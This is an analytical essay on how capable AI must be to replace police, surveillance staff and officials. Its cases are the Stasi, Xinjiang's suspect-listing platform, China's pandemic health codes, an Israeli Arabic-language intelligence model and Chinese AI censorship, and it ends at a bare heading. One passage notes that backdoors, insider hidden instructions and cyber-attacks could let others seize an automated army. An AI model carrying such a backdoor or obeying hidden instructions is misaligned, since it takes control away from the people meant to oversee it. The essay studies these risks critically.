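# How Capable AI Must Be to Automate Policing, Surveillance and State Administration

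## Why rulers need enforcers and officials, and what replacing them would mean

The automation of state control is the use of computer systems, including artificial intelligence (AI), to do work that governments have employed police officers, border guards, tax inspectors and clerks to do. Some of it uses technology that agencies have bought and understood for years, such as database-matching software, cameras that read number plates, and face recognition. Newer systems use large language models, which are AI systems that have learned to read and write language from large amounts of text. Many can also read images. Developers call such a model an AI agent when it carries out a task over many steps by operating software tools. The most capable general models at any date are called frontier models. Less capable, cheaper models include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without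 the developer's permission.

Enforcers and officials now do most of the work of policing, surveillance and state administration. Enforcers, such as police officers, soldiers and border guards, apply the state's coercion directly. Officials, such as tax inspectors, caseworkers and prosecutors, decide or process cases. A government that needs these people has to keep them willing to do the work, so how capable a machine must be to replace them matters for more than the payroll.

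### What the dependence amounts to

A dictator cannot read the mail and patrol the streets himself, so he depends on other people to carry out his orders. They can refuse, change sides, pass secrets to outsiders, or work slowly and badly. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had most of these problems even though it chose its staff unusually carefully. Jens Gieseke describes its methods in *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a reader on the secret police from Germany's federal archive (Bundesarchiv). The ministry suspected anyone who applied unasked of being a spy, in practice required party membership, forbade private contact with the West, and paid far above the national average. Officers could leave only in exceptional cases, and those who did were watched for life. Officers who sought contact with the West risked execution into the 1980s.

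Informants were harder to keep. In the same volume, Bernd Florath writes that some reported on every neighbour while others only lent a flat for secret meetings, and that the ministry dropped a number of them as unproductive or unreliable. Many got out in the 1980s, some by confiding in a friend or pastor, since an informant without cover was useless. In the autumn of 1989, the full-time staff, though heavily armed, did not resist the opening of the Wall, the occupation of their offices or, in the end, the dissolution of the ministry. Gieseke attributes this to years of frustration that turned into helplessness when they faced mass demonstrations. The effect was much the same as if they had refused on principle.

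Rulers depend on enforcers, but a government can survive when its own enforcers fail. The Stasi served East Germany's dictatorship for almost forty years, yet it gave the leadership no warning of the strikes that spread across the country in June 1953. Soviet tanks and summary courts saved the government. A ruler can borrow enforcers from abroad, but he then depends on whoever commands them.

### The argument that AI could end it

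*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their populations, to the extent that they do, largely because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Elections are the visible mechanism, but the need for everyday cooperation may matter more. That need also applies to dictatorships, because even a totalitarian state has to staff its security apparatus.

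Enforcers and officials restrain a government in two ways. If the government mistreats its own forces, or the part of the population it recruits them from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Single officers or whole organisations may also refuse orders. Automation would weaken both restraints. It would also make unrest, the population's last resort, less effective, since a state that can predict unrest may break it up before it puts pressure on anyone.

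Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why a government would replace its enforcers and officials with AI: rivalry with other states, the lower long-run cost of administration, and control. As long as somebody controls them successfully, AI systems do not form their own power base, take bribes or object on grounds of conscience.

Their historical parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or other outside income and so needs its taxpayers less. A ruler with oil money still spends some of it on keeping soldiers and elites loyal. On this argument, automated enforcement would free him from depending on soldiers as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the end point as a dictator with a police force and an army of drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty and suppress uprisings. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes similar scenarios.

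All of this is reasoning about what could happen. Kulveit and colleagues don't study any actual police force or count the jobs that software has eliminated, and they don't specify which technology the change would require.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues, by contrast, that autonomous AI would make authoritarian states less secure, because AI agents can break the law and work against the regime, and a government has no reliable way to motivate or punish them. It adds that automation would leave a growing number of citizens redundant and disaffected. This objection has force against agents with wide discretion, but very little against a number-plate reader, which cannot choose to work against the regime. If simple systems can replace most enforcers and officials, a ruler can avoid relying on AI that might do so, which is one reason to ask how capable AI must be to do the work.

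A ruler who replaced the police with automated systems, whether simple or advanced, would depend instead on a smaller group of technicians and suppliers who build and maintain the machines and hold the passwords. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists backdoors, hidden instructions from insiders and cyber-attacks among the ways others could seize an automated army. The ruler would have fewer people to satisfy, but each could do him more damage, so it is hard to say in general whether he would be safer.

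### How many people it takes now

Ordinary policing in Ireland and Slovenia takes about three officers per thousand inhabitants. The Law Society of Ireland counts 264 officers per 100,000 people in Ireland in 2024, or 2.6 per thousand, and the Slovenian Police's *Number of employees* gives about 3.2 per thousand. For China, *Charted*, from the trade publication GovInsider, gives one officer for every 856 people, or roughly 1.2 per thousand, but the chart is undated, so this figure should be treated only as an order of magnitude.

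Officers are also only part of a police force. The Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026) puts the paid workforce at the equivalent of 234,441 full-time posts on 31 March 2026. Of these, 145,886 were police officers, and the remaining 38% were civilian staff, designated officers and community support officers. Resignation is the mildest form of withdrawal from state service, and the same report shows that 3.2% of officers resigned voluntarily in the preceding year.

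The Stasi was an extreme case of labour-intensive surveillance. On 31 October 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, or roughly one for every 180 inhabitants. Gieseke calls it probably the largest secret security apparatus in the world relative to population, and compares it with the Soviet KGB, which had one staff member for almost 600 inhabitants. The German broadcaster DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that the Stasi also had about 189,000 informants in 1989, higher than an earlier estimate of 174,000, in a country of 16 million. Staff and informants together made up around one person in 57, not counting the regular police.

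From the 1960s, by Gieseke's account, only a fairly small part of the full-time staff dealt with opposition figures, critical writers and the churches, while mass surveillance and its bureaucracy absorbed more and more people. The ministry had employed about 16,000 people in 1956. After 1983 it could hardly grow, because the state was running out of money. A ruler who wants to watch everybody is therefore limited by cost as well as by the need for loyal staff. Cheap software could ease the cost limit even if it never replaces an armed officer.

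### Five steps and a parking fine

State control of a population consists of five steps, and a machine that can do one of them may be no help with the next. Take a driver who leaves her car in a residents' bay and ignores the fine. Procedures differ between countries, but the case will run roughly like this:

1. **Collect information.** A camera or a warden records the number plate, the place and the time.
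2. **Analyse it.** Software checks the plate against the list of permits and payments, and finds the registered keeper of the car.
3. **Decide.** A clerk or a program rules that the driver broke the parking rules, sets the penalty and raises it when no payment arrives.
4. **Act on the person.** Letters come first, and a computer can print and address those. If the driver ignores them, the authority has to take her money or her car. Where the law lets it deduct the debt from wages or a bank account, another computer can do so. Where it does not, somebody has to go to her address.
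5. **Handle errors and appeals.** Perhaps she had sold the car a month earlier. Perhaps a thief had copied the plate, or she had stopped to help an injured cyclist. Someone has to find out whether the story is true.

Mature technology can handle the first two steps and, because the rule is so simple, much of the third. A city that automates these three steps can issue far more fines with the wardens it has. It will then have more unpaid fines to chase and more appeals to hear, so automating the early steps may create work for people in the later ones.

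The fourth step depends heavily on whether a state can act through a database. A program can reach a driver who has a salary and a bank account, but it cannot reach a crowd in a square or someone who is paid in cash and has no fixed address.

The fifth step is the only one a government can leave out. A ruler who refuses to hear appeals doesn't need staff to hear them, and the less he minds punishing the wrong people, the less he loses by refusing. But a state that answers to courts and voters needs either a more accurate system or more officials to correct its mistakes.

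### How far the machine takes over

Any one step can be automated to three degrees. Under assistance, a person decides with AI's help. For example, the software shows a clerk the photograph of the car and suggests a penalty. Under delegation, AI decides, and people review the decision or carry it out. Under replacement, the step needs no person.

Assistance can turn into delegation in practice, even when the rules clearly separate the two. A clerk who approves every suggestion after two seconds has stopped deciding. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, from licence plate readers to military targeting software. It identifies weak compliance by users as one of the features that enabled authoritarian practices, because it cancelled out the human oversight that the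 rules provided for. The comparison is qualitative and covers only systems with enough public documentation in English, so it shows that this happens but not how often. The paper also repeats a claim from earlier literature that AI dramatically reduces the labour and cost of surveillance.

How much a ruler still depends on people varies with the degree of automation. If AI only assists officials, they all stay in place and can still refuse. If the ruler delegates a decision to AI, officials no longer make it, but the enforcers who must carry it out can still refuse. Only replacement removes the possibility of refusal, and only for the task that AI takes over.

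A task is a piece of work, such as reading a number plate. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person does. A parking warden who reads plates also answers questions from strangers, notices that a van is blocking an ambulance, and gives evidence when a driver disputes a fine. An institution is the whole organisation, such as a parking authority, with its jobs, rules, budget, chain of command and legal responsibility. Software may take over a task completely without eliminating the job, because somebody still has to do the other tasks.

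The Stasi's mail surveillance shows that automating one task can do little to reduce headcount. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the ministry's documents, officers in postal uniforms sat in concealed rooms in 15 sorting offices and compared passing mail with boards of names and addresses. Couriers took selected letters to Stasi buildings, where officers steamed them open, copied them and resealed them, usually within twelve hours. From the 1970s the department responsible increasingly used X-ray equipment and machines that opened and closed envelopes, but people still had to judge whether a letter mattered. Its staff grew by 41.5% between 1979 and 1983, and it still employed 2,192 officers in October 1989.

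### Good enough for whom

Absolute capability is whether a system is good enough for a task, while relative capability is whether it is better than a rival's system. An air force needs relative capability, because a missile that worked last year is useless once the other side can shoot it down. A government that controls its own population mostly needs absolute capability. If a camera reads number plates well enough for issuing fines, it will still do so after a foreign lab releases a better model.

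The distinction weakens where people resist. They cover their faces, swap number plates and encrypt their messages, and a foreign government may supply them with better tools. The state's capability relative to theirs then matters again. Rivalry between states, the first of the three incentives that Kulveit and colleagues name, also concerns relative capability. It gives governments a reason to want frontier models for defence and the economy, but it does not raise the capability a system needs to find an unpaid fine.

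Whether a system is good enough depends on which mistakes a government can tolerate. A false positive is a flag on someone the system should have left alone, such as the driver who had already sold the car. A false negative is a failure to flag someone the system should have flagged. Many systems give each person or image a score and raise an alert when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but also flags more innocent people. The false positive rate is the share of people without the property being searched for whom the system flags anyway. The base rate is the share of the screened population that has the property, such as the share of cars on a street that have no permit. Precision is the share of flagged people whom the system flagged correctly. It depends on the base rate as well as the quality of the software, so when police search for something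 very rare, most of the flags can be wrong even if the system seldom errs about any one person.

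## Listing suspects in Xinjiang with simple software and many police

In 2016 and 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, set out to search a whole population for rare targets. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live there. The government had declared a campaign against terrorism after riots in 2009 and a series of deadly attacks. Its main tool was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), software that gathered data on residents, flagged some as suspicious and sent their names to police and local officials.

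Outsiders know the platform mainly from two sources. The first is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), for which the group obtained a copy of the phone app that officers used and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. The second is the China Cables, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. They include four secret bulletins from June 2017 about the platform's daily use. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication", but James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese papers, told the consortium that they matched the official templates in every respect.

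### What the platform joined, and what it flagged

The platform combined records that the state already kept with readings from equipment it could buy. Some of the data came from cameras, including some with face recognition or night vision. "Wifi sniffers" collected the identifying addresses of phones and laptops, and machines at some checkpoints did the same without notice to the people walking through. Drivers had to swipe their identity cards at petrol stations while a camera read the number plate. The platform also collected records of parcel deliveries, electricity use and visitors to housing compounds. National identity card numbers linked all of this data to individuals.

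As far as Human Rights Watch could tell, much of the analysis used simple if-then rules. If the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, for example, someone was sent to find out why. Other triggers were a phone that dropped off the network, unusually high electricity use, a stay abroad that lasted "too long", or a relative who had taken out a new phone number. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

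The bulletins contain the same kind of rule. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account on the same identity card at least three times in less than two years. Its *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) lists 1,535 people from the region who had taken a foreign nationality and then applied for a Chinese visa. Anyone with access to the merged database could have produced either list with a short query.

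Mulvenon disagrees, and described the platform to the consortium as a machine-learning system that replaces human judgement with artificial intelligence. He may be right about parts of it, because Human Rights Watch examined only the app, not the central system. But nothing in the bulletins requires machine learning except recognising faces and reading number plates, and the authorities were acting on these lists in 2017, years before a Chinese police bureau could have used a language model such as DeepSeek.

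### What the officer had to do

A flag arrived on an officer's phone as an "investigative mission". For high electricity use, the screen showed the dates and the meter reading. The officer went to ask about it and picked an explanation from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation. He then had to decide whether the police should investigate the person further. Officers also collected any personal details the platform lacked, such as height, blood type, bank account, relatives and the colour of the car.

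This is assistance in the strict sense, since the software picks the person and a human judges the answer. The checkpoints came closer to delegation. When a machine there identified someone on a list, the app apparently showed officers whether to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them on the spot. One man told Human Rights Watch that an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall a week after his release from detention. He said police took him to the station and advised him to stay at home because the list changed every day.

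The app's menus also show how much information the platform lacked. An officer who had to explain why an identity card had stopped showing up could choose "in hospital", "subjected to criminal detention" or "subjected to political education", so the state apparently sometimes sent officers to look for people it had already locked up.

All this took many people. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit families and report on them, and these visitors also entered information into the platform. One official described colleagues whose eyes were red from trying to keep up with the platform's tasks. The app scored officials on the tasks they completed and logged their location whenever they filed information, and the authorities could detain officials suspected of disloyalty under the same campaign. The Stasi had struggled with informants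 who did as little as possible. Xinjiang's government used software to make shirking harder, which gave it more control over its enforcers and officials, but it still needed them.

### One week in June 2017

The Xinjiang Party Committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that from 19 to 25 June 2017 the platform sent local governments in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 suspicious people. Some of the figures for individual prefectures don't add up, so only the totals are usable.

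| What happened to them | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training", meaning the internment camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Authorities could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Unaccounted for in the bulletin | 419 | 2% |

The list has no category for people whom the check cleared. Even if officers had visited all 419 of the unexplained cases and found them harmless, that would be fewer than one in fifty.

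Officials could not settle some cases because the data were bad. People had moved away, used phones registered to somebody else, or used dead people's identity papers. Other cases involved students and public employees, who were "difficult to handle". The committee responded by telling the police, village organisations, visiting work teams and groups of ten households to enter homes, ask questions and type the answers into the platform. It also told local governments to choose what measure to take against a person by the number and weight of their tags, a points system that a spreadsheet could run and in which several minor tags could add up to a serious case.

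### The recruits

Zenz (2018), in *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*, counted 100,680 security jobs advertised in Xinjiang in the twelve months after Chen Quanguo became the region's party secretary in August 2016, about thirteen times the yearly average for 2009 to 2015. Assistant police made up 86% of them. Most of these recruits were to staff "convenience police stations", small street-corner posts that stood every 300 to 500 metres in the dense parts of Urumqi and Kashgar. The recruits patrolled, ran checkpoints and searched people's phones.

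Xinjiang did not fill every police post it advertised. In samples that Adrian Zenz and James Leibold collected for China Brief's *Chen Quanguo* (2017), recruitment filled 86% of assistant police posts in 2016 but only 63% in 2017. Allowing for unfilled posts and departures, Zenz estimates that Xinjiang had 478 police per 100,000 people in 2017, more than twice his figure for China as a whole. East Germany had about 453 regular police per 100,000 in 1989, not counting the Stasi.

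Many of the recruits were themselves Uyghurs. Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, note that the posts paid well and required little schooling, and regard them as a way of co-opting the recruits. So the government was buying the loyalty of part of the population it feared while it installed the cameras.

Chen had introduced the same street-corner stations in Tibet from 2011 and would probably have hired in Xinjiang with or without the software, so the hiring doesn't show that the platform needed 100,000 new police. Together, the two programmes show how the work was divided. In Urumqi, machines did most of the collecting, while people did nearly everything that involved another person. By 2016 the city had more than 160,000 security cameras and 1,000 people to watch them around the clock, which in three shifts comes to nearly 500 cameras for each person on duty. It also had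 an estimated 86,000 people, including volunteers, working in its "grid" scheme, which divides neighbourhoods into small zones for patrol.

### Pei's case for labour over technology

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that surveillance across China relies more on organised manpower than on technology. China has few full-time secret police. The Diplomat's article of the same title (2024) puts the main domestic security agency at roughly 100,000 agents, whereas the Stasi's ratio of agents to population would give 8.4 million. The Communist Party uses its branches in neighbourhoods, universities and companies to make up the difference with people who are not on the police payroll.

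In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei roughly estimates that China has 9.8 to 15.4 million ordinary informants, most of them unpaid, and 7.3 to 12.7 million people on two watch lists. The informants make up 0.7–1.1% of the population, compared with about 1.2% in East Germany, where the Stasi had 189,000. Relative to population, China has fewer secret police than East Germany did, but not many fewer informants. Before politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch a single target. The grid scheme, now national policy, gives one paid attendant responsibility for about 1,000 residents, so covering the country would take some 1.4 million attendants.

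Pei gives practical reasons why machines have not replaced these people. He told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that a mask or a hat can defeat a face recognition camera and that a phone wrapped in foil can't be tracked, but that people don't know which of their colleagues is an informant. Cameras also need constant cleaning because the country is dusty. Local governments, which fund about 85% of the domestic security budget, have to pay for the cleaning and for upgrades, and Pei rejects the idea that high technology saves them money.

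Pei's evidence is somewhat biased towards this conclusion because he worked largely from the yearbooks of county governments, which report on staff and achievements, while the technical details of the surveillance systems are secret. He says that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part works. He still considers China's system more powerful than the Stasi because of its technology, and gives the example of a traveller from Beijing whom the Shanghai police can locate as soon as she switches on her phone.

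His point about evasion is also weaker in Xinjiang than elsewhere. People there could not avoid surveillance by switching off their phones, because a phone that vanished from the network was itself a reason for a visit. A government can treat such gaps in its data as evidence only if it has enough people to follow them up. Pei therefore thinks that other dictatorships can import the Chinese equipment but not the same degree of control.

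He says the current system could be overwhelmed if another 1% of the population turned to protest, and that it monitors known threats but cannot foresee unknown ones. More or better software might conceivably help with both problems.

### Ten threats in a million

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI will not help with unknown threats. They reason that a low threshold for flagging suspects overworks police and makes innocent people resentful, while a high one misses real opponents. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and expect it to produce "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosens it when the backlash comes.

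Their example is a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, with 99% accuracy. Suppose this means that the system catches 99% of threats and correctly clears 99% of everybody else. It will then flag 9.9 of the ten threats on average. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

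Of every thousand people on the list, about 999 are innocent. The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of threats that the system catches and *f* for the false positive rate, is:

precision = *b* × *s* ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

For half of the flags to be right, the two terms in the denominator have to be equal. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, a thousandth of the rate in the example.

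| False positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |

### Whether better AI could help

Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the case when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. The ruler can't control the base rate, but a better system can have a lower false positive rate while still catching as many threats. They are right that the ruler would still have to choose a threshold. But it matters a good deal to him, and to everyone he rules, whether catching ten opponents means wrongly flagging 10,000 people or ten.

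The easiest way to make the list more precise is to test the people on it again. If the second test is also 99% accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, it clears all but 100 of the 10,000 innocents and keeps 9.8 of the ten threats. The share of people on the list who are threats rises from 0.1% to about 9%. A third such test would leave one innocent person on the list.

It is hard to make a second test independent of the first, however. Suppose half of the 10,000 were flagged because of something that would mislead any checker who saw the same file, such as a cousin's phone registered in their name. A second test then leaves those 5,000 flagged, along with 50 of the others, and precision stays at about 0.2%. A language model that rechecks flagged files may assess them more accurately than a crude rule does, but it uses the same information. An officer who visits the house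 can learn something that isn't in the file, such as that the family is renovating.

This makes the officer's visit valuable. If each visit took two hours, checking 10,000 people would take 500 working weeks of 40 hours. At Xinjiang's level of policing, a region of a million people would have about 4,800 police, who could together check such a list in roughly a tenth of a working week. Checking a new list every week would be a permanent burden, but a heavily policed state could sustain it.

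The pessimistic claim is stronger where the data contain no signal. No model, whatever its size, can distinguish a person who has decided to do something, but has told nobody and bought nothing, from her neighbours. Nor can it pick out somebody who knows what the authorities look for and avoids it. Anastasopoulos and Lian stress that people adapt by inventing new slang, changing their routes and leaving their phones at home, so the model is always trained on behaviour that has already changed.

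The rarity of real threats also makes it hard to measure how well a system works. A government can measure false positives on plenty of harmless people. But with ten real threats in a million people, it has very few cases for measuring how many the system misses, and it knows only about those it has already caught.

Their remaining reason is that officials in a dictatorship falsify their reports, inflating or hiding threats according to what their superiors want to hear. Better models would not fix this, but automated collection should reduce the distortion somewhat, because petrol pumps and wifi sniffers send data to the platform without going through the county party secretary.

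Better AI can considerably reduce the number of innocent people on a list of suspects when several sources of information are available and the targets leave traces, but it cannot find a lone opponent who leaves none. Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI can recognise known people in controlled settings, filter predictable content and sort leads for human review. These easier tasks make up much of a police force's daily work.

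### A government that doesn't mind

False positives seem to have done the ruler little harm in Xinjiang, contrary to what the calculation assumes. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) describes a search through 1,869,310 Uyghur users of Kuai Ya, an app for passing files between phones. The platform found that 40,557 of them, about 2%, belonged to groups of interest and had "harmful tags". Local officials had three days to check these people one by one. They were to prosecute those they suspected of terrorism and put anyone they could not yet clear of suspicion in "concentrated training", where the checks would continue.

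That instruction reverses the burden of proof, which lowers the accuracy the software needs. For half of the accused to be guilty, a court would need the false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 from the example. A government that interns everyone it cannot clear only needs software that narrows the population to a shorter list. The camps held up to a million people, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible.

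The authorities also made the problem easier by changing what they were looking for. Future terrorists are rare and nobody can observe them directly, so the authorities looked instead for traits such as using WhatsApp or having relatives abroad, which are common and which a database can find almost without error. Once such a trait counts as the offence, the base rate is high and precision is no longer a difficulty. Some false positives may even have been useful to the authorities. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that the apparent randomness was part of how the terror worked, because people who don't know what is forbidden are afraid all the time.

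The policing also burdened businesses and residents. China Brief reported bankruptcies, businesses ordered to buy scanners and hire guards, and Han Chinese residents so tired of the checkpoints that they wanted to leave. Private investment in Xinjiang fell by 22% in 2016, but Chen's measures can explain only part of the fall because he didn't arrive until August. These burdens came from the police presence as much as from wrong flags. The central government accepted both in a region it considered a threat, but it might be less willing to accept them in Shanghai.

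### The pandemic health codes

During the pandemic, the Chinese government applied an automated restriction to the whole country. A health code on each person's phone, normally green, yellow or red, could determine whether she could travel, enter a public place or leave home. Alibaba and other large technology companies supplied the technical capacity. The system decided whom to restrict and enforced part of that decision, since a traveller with a red code could not board a train and the police did not need to identify her.

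The screening was sensitive, so it produced false positives. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe people quarantined with a red code who had no clear explanation and no workable way to appeal. Of the five steps of state control, the government had automated the decision and left out the correction of errors.

In 2022, customers of several rural banks in the province of Henan could not withdraw their money after a corruption scandal, and many wanted to travel there to protest. Local officials reportedly repurposed the Covid health code system to stop them, turning the depositors' codes red. The officials already knew whom they wanted to stop, and the infrastructure for stopping people was in place, so they needed only a list of names and permission to edit a database, not a way to predict who would protest. A protest over the frozen accounts still took place in July and ended in violence.

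Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the affair as evidence for the calibration dilemma, but it fits badly. Officials gave healthy depositors red codes on purpose, so the codes were not statistical errors, and a more accurate system would not have prevented them. The damage came from exposure, because everybody in China had such a code and could now see that an official could change its colour for reasons that had nothing to do with health.

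The broader backlash fits their account better. In October 2022 banners attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator" appeared on a Beijing bridge, and in November people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of pandemic restrictions since the pandemic began, while the police continued to detain some of the protesters. The effect of the codes cannot be separated from the effects of the lockdowns themselves, the economy and a milder variant of the virus.

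The cameras and phone records were of little use against crowds that shared a grievance and had no leader to single out. Pei told Cheung that the protests surprised Beijing partly because they began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from a Politburo that did not meet that day, and a better algorithm for spotting protesters would not have shortened that delay.

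## Reading messages and watching cameras with language models

Xinjiang's platform could flag a resident for having WhatsApp on her phone, because a database can record that the app is installed. But a person had to read her messages to learn what she had written. The Stasi likewise had machines to open envelopes, but its officers had to read the letters.

Large language models can do part of this reading. They are needed much less to collect the material, since phone taps, cameras and purchased records already supply more than any agency's staff can look at. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that mass surveillance in the United States has been impractical because no agency had the manpower to read every message or watch every camera, and that AI removes this limit. As he reads the law, the government may obtain in bulk,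 without a warrant, the data that people share with their banks, phone carriers and email providers. He was writing about the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance.

### From matching words to answering questions

A keyword search returns every message that contains a listed word. A search for "protest" finds a football fan protesting about a referee but misses two friends who agree to "go for a walk" in the main square on Friday. A language model can read the whole conversation and answer a question in ordinary language, such as whether these two people plan to meet. It can also translate the conversation or summarize a month of messages in a paragraph.

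Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces usually a little shorter than a word, and suppliers charge by the million tokens. An archive of intercepted messages is usually too large to give to a model all at once, so other software first picks out passages that look relevant to the question. If that search misses the important message, the model's answer will leave it out.

A language model that accepts images can also describe what is happening in them, for example that two people are pasting up a poster while a third watches the street. The police can then search months of these descriptions as text. Object detectors, which are older and cheaper, only draw boxes around things and label them "person", "car" or "bag".

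A language model produces probable text, so its answers may state fluently that two people met when they never did. A keyword search can't make this kind of error, because even a useless result contains the word.

### An Arabic model for Israeli intelligence

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, set out to build a model that could answer questions about individual Palestinians. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, draws on three Israeli security sources and a public lecture by the project's apparent leader, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff.

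Sayedoff recalled that when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, his colleagues imagined replacing all intelligence officers with AI agents that would read everything every five minutes and predict the next terrorist. They made little progress at first. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it run the model on an internal, offline system. The models available then also handled only standard Arabic, which is used in newspapers and official letters, and not the Arabic Palestinians speak on the phone.

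So the unit needed recordings of speech more than a more capable general model. One source said it trained its own model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. An analyst reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 3,000 years to read it all. Most of it had no intelligence value, but a security source said that even a call telling someone to come outside and meet a friend waiting by the school was "gold" for training, because transcripts of spoken dialect are scarce on the internet. After October 2023, reservists who knew how to build such models also joined the unit from Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Israeli company AI21 Labs.

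+972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had deployed the large model. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, which summarises a New York Times report, describes an Arabic chatbot that is probably an early version of it. Analysts used the chatbot to study reactions to the killing of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024. It sometimes failed to understand modern slang and words borrowed from English, and officers specialising in dialects had to correct it. When asked for images of weapons, it occasionally returned pictures of pipes. The officials interviewed still thought it had greatly sped up their research. They gave no error rate, so we cannot tell how often an analyst who trusted the chatbot would have been wrong.

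The smaller language models that the unit already had may have had a greater effect. They transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew, sort them and pick out people who express anger at the occupation. One source described a model that looks for words indicating "troublemaking". According to +972 Magazine, commanders in the West Bank can now read the translated material without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centres.

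This is assistance, since a commander still chooses whom to arrest, but it removes a group of officials who could disclose what they had seen. More than a decade ago, former soldiers of Unit 8200 testified that they had listened in on uninvolved civilians to find material for blackmail, such as debts, illnesses and sexual orientation. If software does the listening, fewer people will know about such practices and be able to testify.

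Intelligence sources told the investigation that these models, together with large-scale surveillance, had significantly increased the frequency of arrests. They supplied no numbers, and the war that began in October 2023 would have raised arrests anyway. But the models could plausibly have contributed, because a vague suspicion can be enough for six months of administrative detention, which the army can extend without charge or trial. One source spoke of a division commander who "wants 100 arrests per month". To support such arrests, a model only has to supply names with something incriminating attached. Soldiers still have to make the arrests, so a longer list increases their workload.

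### What Chinese censors leave to people

Censors in China have delegated more of their work to AI. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, finds that AI now does much of the work of online censorship. It scans posts, flags suspected violations and deletes banned material within seconds. Platforms are legally responsible for what their users publish, so they need this software. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell it to smaller firms that could not develop it themselves.

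Baidu's product divides the work between models and human reviewers. The models examine text, images, audio and video and estimate the probability that each item breaks the rules. Depending on the score, the system blocks the item, limits its spread or queues it for a person. Human reviewers handle satire, coded speech and anything else whose meaning depends on context. Baidu says that their rulings go back into the training data, so the models may later handle similar cases without a person. Obvious violations need no human review, so the system effectively replaces reviewers for that one task. However, this description comes from Baidu, which sells the product and doesn't publish the share of posts that reach a person.

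Job advertisements provide more independent evidence. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 from 2025 and found employers still looking for reviewers with "political acumen" and a sense for news. The usual requirements were a bachelor's degree and basic computer skills, and the most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840).

Human reviewers are paid little, but a model costs far less per word. At ten cents per million tokens, the price Dwarkesh gives for a fairly good open-weight model, $420 buys 4.2 billion tokens. A person who reads 250 words a minute for 160 hours a month covers about 2.4 million words, so the company would get roughly a thousand times as much reading for its money from the model. If it still hires the graduate, it presumably needs someone to do what the model does badly, or to be held responsible when a forbidden post gets through.

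Censorship is hard to automate in large part because the party's limits shift with events and users invent new nicknames and puns as soon as censors learn the old ones. A more capable model might well recognise a new pun, but it can't apply a change in the party line until somebody supplies the new line. Ryan and colleagues call human reviewers indispensable but expect future advances to minimise the need for them. Both can be true if the number of reviewers falls while a few remain to interpret politics. Job advertisements can't settle whether this is happening, because they show that companies are hiring, but not how many reviewers each million posts now requires.

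### Languages the models read badly

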